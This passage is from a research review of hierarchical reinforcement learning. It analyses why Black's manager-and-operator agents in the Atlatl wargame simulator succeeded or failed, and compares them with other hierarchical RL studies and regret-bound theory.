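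The hierarchy played five scenarios: two units against one, three against two, six against four, twelve against six, and a maze with three cities. According to Black, it showed no sign of learning and did worse than both a rule-based agent and a flat learning agent. A large number of units can't fully explain the failure, since the smallest scenario had only three units in total.

If the workers were as unpredictable as Rood believed, the manager would have struggled to tell good orders from bad ones. Suppose one order earns 10 points and another earns 0 when the worker carries them out, but the worker does so only 10% of the time and otherwise does something else that earns 5. The two orders then average 5.5 and 4.5 points, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 1. If results vary as much as before from game to game, the manager needs about 100 times as many attempts to detect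 the gap.

One could test this explanation by keeping the manager and replacing its workers with scripts that follow its movement orders. The next hierarchy used scripted workers, but it also changed the manager's algorithm, the choice of orders and the number of units that shared each order.

### A learned Manager with scripted Operators

*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) uses scripts for the fighting and reinforcement learning only for the higher-level decisions. Each side had six or nine units on a 10×10 board with one or two cities, so blue had two or three Managers with three Operators each. An Operator outside its Objective Area walked toward it. Once inside, it followed Pass-Agg's rules, applied only to what was in the area. Whether inside or outside, it attacked any enemy next to it, even one just across the boundary.

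Black ran the experiment five times, each time with a different set of ten starting positions. A new Manager trained on each set for 10 million steps, then played 100,000 games from the same ten positions. The table compares this hybrid with two flat agents, one learned and one scripted. The scripted agent, Pass-Agg, was also the opponent in every game.

| Set of starting positions | Flat scripted agent | Flat learned agent | Hybrid |
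|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 |
| Average given by Black | −0.9 | −603.4 | 490.0 |

The scripted agent's five scores average 44.8, not −0.9, but the hybrid is more than 440 points ahead either way. Its lead ranged from 131 to 735 points across the five sets. If those sets are a fair sample, the average lead of 445 has a standard error of about 123, so the hybrid would probably also win from other sets of ten positions if it could practise on them first.

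The Manager had seen every opening many times, though the games weren't identical because Pass-Agg chooses its targets at random. Black couldn't get a Manager of this kind to play well from fresh starts, though all five were still improving when training ended. Black and Darken call the approach robust and adaptable, but tests on ten familiar positions aren't enough to support that.

The flat learned agent was also a weak baseline. It used the global view, which had scored about 496 points lower than the local view on 10×10 boards in the board-size experiment. Adding 496 points to its average here would still leave it at about −107, far behind the hybrid. Its training probably also included fewer unit actions. Both agents trained for 10 million steps, but each step was one unit's action for the flat agent and normally one order for the Manager. Each order covers at least one turn for three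 units, so the Manager's training would have included at least 30 million unit actions.

### Choosing among several policies

Black had also developed a way to combine several policies, called a multi-model. Each policy has its own neural network, which predicts the final score of the game if blue follows that policy to the end and red plays Pass-Agg. Whenever a unit has to act, a selector compares the predictions and lets the policy with the highest one choose the action:

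$$i^* = \arg\max_i \hat V_i(s)$$

Here $\hat V_i(s)$ is the predicted final score for policy $i$ from state $s$. If the prediction is 40 for a defensive script and 65 for an aggressive one, the selector uses the aggressive script for the move. It then compares them again for the next unit. PHANG-MAN also switched between policies, but its selector was trained with reinforcement learning.

If the predictions were perfect, switching policies couldn't lower the expected score. After a move by the policy with an expected score of 65, continuing with that policy would still lead to 65 on average, and the selector switches only if another policy has a higher expected score. But real predictions contain errors, and choosing the highest of several predictions favours policies whose scores the networks overestimate.

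The method worked well on 5×5 boards with fresh starts and two to four units a side. The best single policy, a script, scored 80.3. A selector with three scripts scored 82.8, and one with four scored 93.8. Adding two learned policies raised the score to 125.5, and adding two more raised it to 130.5, though the last increase wasn't statistically significant. On their own, the four learned policies scored between −103.3 and 21.8. The largest selector still used them for about a quarter of its decisions, which suggests that weak policies can be useful in particular situations.

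The networks' predictions were off by 65 to 80 points on average and were about twice as accurate in the last third of the game as in the first. The networks had trained on the same kind of game that Black used to test the selector, an advantage that most of the networks in the three-level agent didn't have.

### Three levels on a 20×20 board

For the 20×20 board, Black gave every level a selector that chose among both scripted and learned policies. Operators had 11 policies to choose from, Managers had 12 and Commanders had seven.

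Black trained the levels separately. Operators trained on 5×5 boards with up to nine units per side. Managers trained on 10×10 boards with scripted Operators, and Commanders trained on 20×20 boards with scripted Managers and Operators. Commanders trained for only 1 million steps because their games took so long. Black generated another 456 million examples to train the prediction networks.

In the final test, the full three-level agent averaged −948.6 over 10,000 games against Pass-Agg, all from fresh starts. Pass-Agg averaged 94.5 when it played blue as a flat agent. The standard errors were 8.7 and 12.0, so chance can't explain the 1,043-point gap.

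Black then tested variants that used a single policy at some or all levels. The Balanced script keeps units in a city if they are already there. Otherwise it sends them to an unclaimed city, failing that to a city red owns, and failing that toward the nearest enemy. The City scripts for Commanders and Managers do the same but never send units after the nearest enemy. A City Operator walks to the nearest city and stays there, attacking only adjacent enemies. "Boron" is a policy trained on the same kind of reward as the hybrid's Managers.

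| Commander | Manager | Operators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pass-Agg | 94.5 |
| City script | City script | City script | −8.8 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Pass-Agg | −151.7 |
| Balanced script | Selector | Pass-Agg | −277.8 |
| City script | City script | Selector | −908.0 |
| Balanced script | Selector | Selector | −915.6 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Selector | −920.8 |
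| Selector | Selector | Selector | −948.6 |
| Learned, for cities | Learned, for cities | Learned, for cities | −1,669.9 |
| Balanced script | City script | Boron | −1,699.3 |

Another variant, which Black lists as "RLBoron - RLBoron" without naming a policy for the remaining level, scored −1,482.4.

### Where the points were lost

Using selector Operators lowered scores the most. Under Balanced scripts, the score fell from −151.7 to −920.8 when they replaced Pass-Agg Operators. Under City scripts, it fell from −8.8 to −908.0 when they replaced City Operators.

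Replacing only the scripted Manager lowered the score much less, from −151.7 to −277.8. Once the Operators used a selector, the policies above them made little difference. The four variants with selector Operators all scored between −908.0 and −948.6, and Black found no reliable differences between them in a significance test.

Changing one level at a time gives a rough breakdown of the gap between flat Pass-Agg and the full agent. Putting Pass-Agg's units under Balanced scripts lowers the score by 246 points. Switching to selector Managers lowers it by another 126, selector Operators by 638 and the selector Commander by 33. Switching the Operators before the Managers raises the Operators' share to 769 points. The Operators therefore account for 61% to 74% of the gap, depending on the order.

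Pass-Agg was one of the 11 policies available to these Operators. Under Balanced scripts, a selector that always chose Pass-Agg would have scored about −151.7, so the problem was the actual selector's choices. Its networks had learned to predict the final score of a 25-phase game on a separate 5×5 board. In the full game, those 25 hexagons are part of a larger fight, where enemies can arrive from outside and the units may soon be ordered to leave. A policy that does well in the small game may therefore be the wrong choice in the full one.

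The Boron Operator was the best of the 11 Operators in tests on 5×5 boards, scoring 144.5 against Pass-Agg's 113.3, but it produced the worst score in the table in the full game. The most similar variant with Pass-Agg Operators scored −151.7, although its Manager used the Balanced script instead of the City script.

This may also be why the selector failed. Networks trained on 5×5 games would learn that Boron does well there, and the selector would then use it in a larger game where it does badly. Counting how often the selector used each policy would help test this, but Black gives those counts only for the earlier 5×5 experiment.

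One possible reason for Boron's decline is that learned Operators can't observe an enemy just outside their Objective Area, whereas scripted Operators still check all their neighbouring hexagons for targets. None of the variants tests this difference on its own.

The two all-scripted hierarchies, which involved no learning, also scored lower than flat Pass-Agg, by 103 points with City scripts and 246 with Balanced ones. The Balanced comparison is more useful because its Operators fight by nearly the same rules as the flat agent. Flat Pass-Agg can respond each turn to the nearest enemy or city anywhere on the board, whereas a unit in the hierarchy has to stay in its area until its next order.

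The City scripts may have done better because cities are worth so many points. Owning every city for all 80 phases earns 1,920 points, as much as destroying 19 infantry units. Black suggests more generally that building a simple strategy around one important objective may work better in a complex environment than trying to optimise many things.

### Signs of trouble on smaller boards

Before combining the levels, Black tested each policy separately in 10,000 games with fresh starts. The table shows the best score at each level.

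| Level | Board | Best learned policy | Best script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5×5 | 144.5 | 123.6 |
| Manager | 10×10 | 53.0 | 195.2 |
| Commander | 20×20 | −391.1 | −784.3 |

The best learned Manager was already 142 points behind the best scripted one on a 10×10 board, the same size the hybrid had played on. These Managers had no Commander above them, so neither the 20×20 board nor the third level can explain the gap.

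The Manager that learned from the hybrid's reward scored 0.4, whereas the hybrid had averaged 490.0. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the new games had 3 to 18 blue units and up to 18 red ones, and some had no city. The Manager also had to play from fresh starts, with a coarser view and nine possible orders instead of 49. Most of the other learned Managers had half as much training as the hybrid's Manager.

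Learned Commanders did better than scripted ones, although all seven had negative scores. Black doesn't report a final-test result for the best learned Commander with scripts at both levels below it, though that would have been useful.

The Balanced Commander scored −792.3 in the separate test but −151.7 in the final one, apparently with the same scripts below it. Sampling error is only about 17 points, so the tests must have differed in some other, unexplained way. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one of these tests than between them.

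Commander predictions were also less accurate than Operator predictions. They were off by an average of 408 to 690 points, depending on the policy, while the best and worst Commanders differed by 675 points in average score. Some of that error comes from chance events that no network could predict, but it still suggests that a Commander's selector had little reliable information to use.

However, the agent's point losses didn't follow this pattern. The Operators made the most accurate predictions but lost the most points, while the Commander's selector lost only 33. Black measured each network's accuracy on the kind of game it had trained on, which was full 20×20 games for the Commander networks and isolated 5×5 games for the Operator networks. How well the training matched the final game may therefore have mattered more than accuracy in training.

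### What changed after the hybrid

The hybrid and the three-level agent both used Managers and Operators, but they had little else in common.

| | Hybrid | Three-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 10×10 | 20×20 |
| Units per side | 6 or 9 | 9 to 27 |
| Length of game | 40 phases | 80 phases |
| Starting positions | Ten, the same in training and testing | New every game |
| Commander | None | Selector among seven policies |
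| Manager | One learned policy | Selector among 12 policies |
| Operators | Script | Selector among 11 policies |
| Manager's view | 7×7 grid | 5×5 grid |
| Manager's possible orders | 49 | 9 |
| Objective Area | Up to 19 hexagons, in rings | 5×5 square |
| Operators in Manager training and in the final test | The same script | Script in training, selector in the test |

Black also changed how the learned Managers explored during training. Comparing the two overall scores doesn't show which of these changes hurt performance, but the variants and separate tests help narrow it down.

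### Weighing Black's explanations

One of Black's explanations is that errors compound. A poor Commander order can put a Manager in an unusual position, leading to a poor Manager order and then to poor decisions by the Operators. But replacing the selectors at both upper levels with Balanced scripts only raised the score from −948.6 to −920.8. Scripts can give bad orders too, so some errors may still have compounded. However, the same scripts did far better with Pass-Agg Operators, which suggests that the loss came mainly from the bottom level of the hierarchy.

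Black also suggests that the levels depend too heavily on each other, so that a good decision at one level is wasted if the next level can't use it. The variants give this some support. Selector Managers lowered the score by 126 points with Pass-Agg Operators but made no clear difference with selector Operators, even though scores could have fallen further, since other variants scored below −1,600. The quality of the orders seems to have mattered less when the Operators played badly, much as Rood had argued about unpredictable workers.

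Training Managers with one kind of Operator and testing them with another could cause a similar problem, and Black acknowledges this limitation. But this mismatch can't explain most of the loss, because the Balanced scripts had never adapted to any particular Operators and the score still fell by 769 points when the Operators beneath them changed.

Another possible explanation is that Black didn't retune the learning settings after combining the levels, so they may no longer have suited the whole agent. No variant tests this. Better settings might have improved the learned policies, but the all-scripted hierarchies had no learning settings and still did worse than flat Pass-Agg.

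The coarser grids could help explain why the learned Managers did so poorly on 10×10 boards, although Black introduced the grids and fresh starts together. The grids are less likely to have caused the Operators' losses, because the Operators' own input kept its 7×7 format.

Black also points to the larger board and recommends increasing the difficulty more gradually. The City-script hierarchy nearly broke even on the 20×20 board, so three levels can play there without collapsing. But scripts don't learn, so this result doesn't show how much harder the larger board made learning.

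The hybrid succeeded with a single learned Manager policy and scripted Operators. Testing that combination on the 20×20 board would have been most informative, but Black doesn't report such a test. The closest variant used a selector among 12 Manager policies and scored −277.8. The only variant that clearly used a single learned policy for its Managers also used learned Operators, which could have caused most of its losses.

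## When does a hierarchy scale better than a flat agent?

Outside Atlatl, several hierarchies have overtaken flat methods as researchers added workers, rooms or open ground to a task. Most had advantages that the failed hierarchies lacked, such as a short list of well-chosen orders or workers that could already follow them.

### Adding workers

Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the feudal scheme to one manager with several workers that act at the same time. They compare the manager's problem to the principal-agent problem in economics, where one party must get another to act on its behalf by choosing what to pay for. In their method, FMH, only the manager receives the task's reward, and the manager's orders determine the workers' rewards.

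Their main task involves a speaker and a listener. The listener can move among coloured landmarks but doesn't know which one is its target. The speaker sees the target's colour but can't move or see the listener. Without a hierarchy, both get more reward the closer the listener is to the target, and they have to work out a code for the colours while the listener is still learning to move. In FMH, the speaker is the manager and each message is an order to go to a particular landmark. As in Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, the listener gets more reward the closer it is to that landmark, even if it's the wrong one.

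Ahilan and Dayan trained the workers for 10,000 episodes before the manager started learning, so that it wouldn't give up on difficult subgoals too early. During those episodes, the manager gave orders more or less at random. They also kept each order in force for eight steps at a time, in episodes of 25 steps. Keeping orders in force mattered more than the pretraining. When the manager gave a new order at every step, their method, FMH, did only about as well as MADDPG, a flat method, but repeating each order once greatly improved it. Without pretraining, FMH still beat both flat methods tested.

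The table shows average rewards per listener after 100,000 episodes. In MADDPG, the agents share a reward, and during training each has a critic that takes in every agent's observations and actions. In DDPG, each agent learns only from its own observations. An agent that simply heads for the centre of six landmarks scores −18.95.

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | FMH's lead over MADDPG |
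|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | 8.17 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | 11.30 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | 10.84 |

The hierarchy (FMH) had no advantage over MADDPG with one listener and up to six landmarks. With six landmarks, its lead grew to about 11 points at five listeners and stayed near that at ten, where MADDPG did worse than the agent that heads for the centre. FMH's score also slipped at ten listeners, although it was still changing when training ended.

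The shared reward probably explains part of the gap. Suppose ten listeners' scores vary independently and by the same amount. If one listener improves by 10 points, the average rises by only 1 point, but random variation in the average is still about a third as large as in a single score. Detecting the improvement from the average therefore takes about ten times as many episodes as detecting it from that listener's own score. FMH's workers avoid this problem because each has its own reward. Its manager still learns from the average, which may be why ten listeners were harder for it.

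In another task, three workers had to cover three of six landmarks without colliding. FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and both flat methods had over four times as many collisions as FMH. When one worker was faster than the others and one target was much farther away, the manager always sent the fast worker to the distant target.

Ahilan and Dayan say these results depend on the manager having an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. Their tasks meet this condition almost perfectly, because the list of subgoals contains every place a listener might need to go and never has more than 12 entries. The experiments also added landmarks and listeners without adding distance, so they provide little evidence about longer journeys.

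### Larger buildings

*Room Clearance with Feudal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Charlesworth, Millea et al., 2021) uses a similar design for searching a building in a gridworld. The team has to make every room safe at the same time. A safe room becomes unsafe again if it is empty and connects to an unsafe one, so leaving a room too early can undo work in several others. The manager tells each worker to go through a particular door or to wait. The worker observes only its current room and its order, and gets 10 points for carrying out the order or −10 for carrying out a different one.

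The first test had two workers and stored Q-values in tables. On the larger of two maps, the hierarchy learned the task in about 300 episodes. A flat agent that chose both workers' moves together took more than 150,000 episodes and found a slightly worse solution.

The 500-fold difference is large, but the flat agent's design made its task unusually hard. With two workers and six possible actions for each, it had to choose among 36 pairs of actions. With eight workers, it would have to choose among about 1.7 million combinations. Black's flat agents in Atlatl avoid this growth by choosing an action for one unit at a time. Charlesworth and colleagues didn't report a flat comparison on their larger maps.

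With neural networks instead of tables, the hierarchy also solved maps that needed three or four workers. But it made almost no progress on a realistic floor plan with eight workers and many different rooms. The manager took a long time to learn how to reach some rooms, so the workers got little practice there and stayed unreliable, which held back the manager's learning.

Charlesworth and colleagues found two solutions. They could either script the workers or train them first, starting them in random rooms with random orders, and then freeze them. The manager learned to clear the building either way. This is unusually direct evidence that a larger environment can disrupt coordination between the levels, since the floor plan stayed the same and the main change was in how the workers got their skills.

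The manager also needed a better set of orders for some plans. In one scenario, a worker that entered a room alone could kill the enemy inside but would die too, while two workers entering together could both survive. With the original orders, the manager could not control when a worker went through a door. Charlesworth and colleagues changed the orders so that a worker waited at the door until ordered to go through. With an added penalty for casualties, the manager then learned to keep all four workers alive.

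### Larger grids with the same number of agents

When units and space are added together, it is hard to tell which causes a problem. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) comes closer to separating the two effects by testing ten agents on grids of 9×9, 12×12 and 15×15. Space per agent rose from about 8 cells to 22.5, while the share of cells containing food fell from about 10% to 5%.

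An agent gets an immediate reward for eating food. Delivering food to the centre earns no immediate reward but lengthens the episode, which gives the whole team more time to collect food. Episodes start with 100 steps and can last up to 500. All the methods did well on the smallest grid. On the largest, agents trained with the three flat methods learned only to pursue their individual rewards, while the hierarchy still did well.

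In this hierarchy, neighbouring workers exchange messages, and the manager sends each worker a new goal every five steps. The goals are lists of numbers whose meaning the agent learns during training, so the designers didn't have to supply a list of places. The worker's reward at each step is

$$r_w = \frac{A_m}{c}$$

where $c$ is the number of steps the goal lasts and $A_m$ is the manager's advantage, the amount by which the goal turned out better than the manager expected. If the manager expected a return of 20 and got 25, the worker receives 1 point for each of the five steps. A worker that reached its target by crossing a costly hazard would therefore get less reward than one that avoided it.

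Marzi and colleagues prove that this reward agrees with the task's reward if one level trains while the others stay fixed, orders are short and rewards lose little value over time. But in their experiments, they trained all the levels at once. The better results on large grids show that a hierarchy can scale without frozen workers, at least with a reward like this one.

Another experiment used three levels of control for robots exploring an area. Each quarter of the area had a middle-level manager, and robots changed managers when they entered another quarter. This hierarchy did better than the flat methods when the team was large. The third level helped here only when robots changed managers according to their positions. When each robot kept the same manager for the whole episode, three levels did only about as well as two, and both did worse than the version in which robots changed managers.

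The method had no such advantage in battles of six units against five in the video game StarCraft. It won about as often as the better flat methods but learned more slowly. Marzi and colleagues hadn't tuned it for this game, and all the units shared one reward, which made it harder to judge each goal. Still, these battles resemble Atlatl more than the food-collecting task does.

### Longer tasks and more data

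*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more experience is enough for a flat agent to handle larger tasks. It used up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The agents learned only from these recordings, so better exploration can't explain any differences in their results. The tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles, and guiding a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

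None of the four flat methods solved all four tasks. Their success rates often levelled off well below 100% despite more data, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. The same methods generally kept improving on two cubes with data recorded in the same way, which suggests the data was good enough. A network about 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

Park and colleagues blame the long horizon, the number of decisions between an action and its result. They tested this with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 positions to 4,096, an agent that used one-step value updates got worse faster than one that used 64-step updates. The one-step agent's value estimates were much less accurate, even though its individual corrections looked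 about as accurate as the other agent's.

Small errors can add up because each estimate is based on the next one. If every update introduced an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error over 4,096 one-step links would be about 41. With 64-step updates, there would be 64 links and the total error would be 0.64.

Longer updates alone substantially improved a flat agent on many of the robot tasks, with the same size of network. A different set of tasks, including the eight cubes, benefited from splitting the policy into a manager that predicts a state several steps ahead and a worker that predicts how to get there. Park and colleagues combined the two ideas in SHARSA, whose manager proposes several subgoals and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered them all, even with a billion steps.

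SHARSA also avoids a common coordination problem. Its manager learns the value of states reached in the recordings, so this information stays accurate while the worker learns. The worker must still be able to reach those states when the agent acts.

Nachum and colleagues traced most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration. These results suggest that hierarchy also has another benefit on much longer tasks, where longer updates sometimes weren't enough without a manager.

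### When the parts of a task repeat

Wen, Precup and colleagues, in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), work out what kind of environment should favour a hierarchy. They study regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with one that already follows the best policy. For a standard flat algorithm, an upper bound on regret is roughly

$$H^{3/2}\,|S|\,\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

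where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $T$ the number of episodes. If the environment splits into parts and the agent knows which parts are alike, the bound becomes

$$H^{3/2}\,M\sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

Here $K$ is the number of kinds of part, where two parts are of the same kind if every action has the same effects and rewards in both. $M$ is the number of states in the largest part, including its exits, which are the states just outside the part that the agent can step into from it.

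For example, one unit on a 20×20 board of square cells has four possible moves. Walls divide the board into sixteen 5×5 rooms, with one door in each side of a room. Doors at the edge of the board lead to the opposite edge, so every room has four exits. With 25 cells and four exits per room, $M = 25 + 4 = 29$.

If the rooms are all alike, $K = 1$ and $M\sqrt{K} = 29$, compared with 400 for the flat agent. If they are all different, $K = 16$ and $M\sqrt{K} = 116$. According to these bounds, the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss below a given level grows with the square of these values. The flat agent would therefore need about 190 times as many episodes as the hierarchy if the rooms are identical, and 12 times as many if they are all different. These are ratios between upper bounds, so the actual ratios could be larger or smaller.

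When all the rooms differ, the hierarchical agent has nothing to reuse. It has to learn about $MK = 464$ states, more than the 400 on the board because the exits count twice. Wen and colleagues expect dramatic improvements only when $MK$ is much smaller than the number of states. The hierarchical agent still has an advantage because it has the information that a move can't take the unit to a distant room, but a flat agent with the same information might do equally well.

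Small differences between rooms can also reduce the saving. If the doors at the edge of the board are missing, corner and side rooms differ from those in the middle. This makes nine kinds of room and raises $M\sqrt{K}$ from 29 to 87, even if the rooms look the same inside.

A hierarchy also needs few exits if it is to save computation. Wen and colleagues describe a planner that first finds good ways to leave each kind of room, then plans a route between exits. Leaving out a factor that both planners share, the costs are roughly

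$$|S|^2\,|A| \quad \text{(flat)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad X\left(KM^2|A| + |E|^2\right) \quad \text{(hierarchical)}$$

$|E|$ is the total number of exit states. $X$ is the number of sets of exit values the planner uses for each kind of room. If moves always have the same result, one set per exit is enough to find the best plan. The table applies both formulas to the example and adds a version without walls, where a unit can leave its area from any edge cell.

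| Layout | $M$ | $K$ | $M\sqrt{K}$ | Planning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided board | 400 | 1 | 400 | 640,000 |
| Sixteen identical rooms with doors | 29 | 1 | 29 | 29,840 |
| Sixteen different rooms with doors | 29 | 16 | 116 | 231,680 |
| Sixteen identical areas without walls | 45 | 1 | 45 | 1,472,720 |

Removing the walls increases the learning bound only a little, but hierarchical planning then takes more than twice as much computation as flat planning. Each area now has 20 exits instead of four, and the board has 256 exit states instead of 64. If moves have random results, the difference could be much greater. Wen and colleagues show that the planner may then need to consider many combinations of exit values. With ten possible values per exit, there are 10,000 combinations for four exits and $10^{20}$ for twenty.

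Atlatl's 5×5 Objective Areas have no walls either. Each area can also contain several units, which makes it far more complicated than a room with one unit. Three identical units per side can occupy 25 hexagons in about 3.5 million ways, compared with about $10^{14}$ on the whole 20×20 board, so treating areas separately could in principle greatly reduce the number of arrangements to consider. But an enemy can attack from just outside an area, and several groups act at once, so the areas aren't the separate problems that the theorem assumes.

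### Paying for the hierarchy

Wen and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how to divide the environment. Feser, Filippi and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, make the same assumption in proving a regret bound for managers that set subgoals. An agent without this knowledge has to discover a division, and Klissarov and colleagues argue that later savings must repay the cost. If discovery takes $D$ episodes and each task takes $F$ episodes with a flat agent but only $L$ with the hierarchy, the agent breaks even after

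$$N = \frac{D}{F - L}$$

tasks. Ahilan and Dayan's results show how much this can vary. With one listener and six landmarks, FMH's score settled after 57,000 episodes and MADDPG's after 66,000, so the hierarchy saved 9,000. If finding the subgoals had taken 90,000 episodes, it would have needed ten such tasks to repay the cost. With three landmarks, FMH took 56,000 episodes and MADDPG only 24,000. Even if the agent reused its workers and skipped the 10,000 episodes of pretraining, the hierarchy would still be slower, so no amount of reuse on that task would repay anything.

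In the room-clearance test, by contrast, the hierarchy saved about 150,000 episodes on a single map, so discovering it could have taken nearly that many and still been worthwhile. But in both studies the designers supplied the landmarks, rooms and doors. The comparisons therefore show how well an agent learns with a good hierarchy, not how much training it takes to find one.

### What the successes have in common

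The table compares these studies with the Atlatl hierarchies.

| Hierarchy | Orders | Workers while the manager learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMH | Up to 12 landmarks | Pretrained | Clear lead with three or more listeners |
| Room clearance, eight workers | Doors, or wait | Learning at the same time | Almost no progress |
| Room clearance, eight workers | Doors, or wait | Frozen or scripted | Solved |
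| Marzi and colleagues | Learned goals | Learning at the same time | Lead on larger grids, none in StarCraft |
| Rood's hierarchy | Any hexagon | Unpredictable, according to Rood | No sign of learning |
| Black's hybrid | 49 areas | Scripted | Large lead from familiar starts |
| Black's three-level agent | Nine areas at each upper level | Scripted, then replaced | Heavy losses |

Dependable workers may explain much of this pattern. The result of the room-clearance study depended on them, and their absence could explain Rood's failure. But they aren't always necessary, since Marzi and colleagues trained every level together, as did Levy and colleagues with their three-level HAC agents. They also aren't sufficient, since even the fully scripted hierarchies in Atlatl scored lower than flat Pass-Agg.

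A short list of useful orders also seems to help. Landmarks and doors closely match the choices those tasks require, whereas Rood's manager had far more orders to learn about and Black's nine areas left out some useful ones. But the choice of areas can't explain Black's largest loss, which came from changing the Operators while keeping the same scripts.

That loss fits better with another difference, in how much a worker's job depends on what happens elsewhere. A listener can reach its landmark whatever the other listeners do, and a worker in the building can carry out most orders within one room. Black's learned Operators, by contrast, had trained in isolation and then had to fight in areas open to attack from outside. The hybrid's areas were also open, but its scripted Operators could respond to such attacks.

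Familiar test conditions probably helped some of the successful agents. The hybrid played from the same ten positions it had trained on, and the room-clearance agents learned each floor plan separately. But familiarity can't be essential, because FMH succeeded with targets that changed at random from one episode to the next. Its listeners still had the same job, which was to go to the landmark their manager named, whereas in Atlatl a new starting position can change both the best order and the best way to carry it out.
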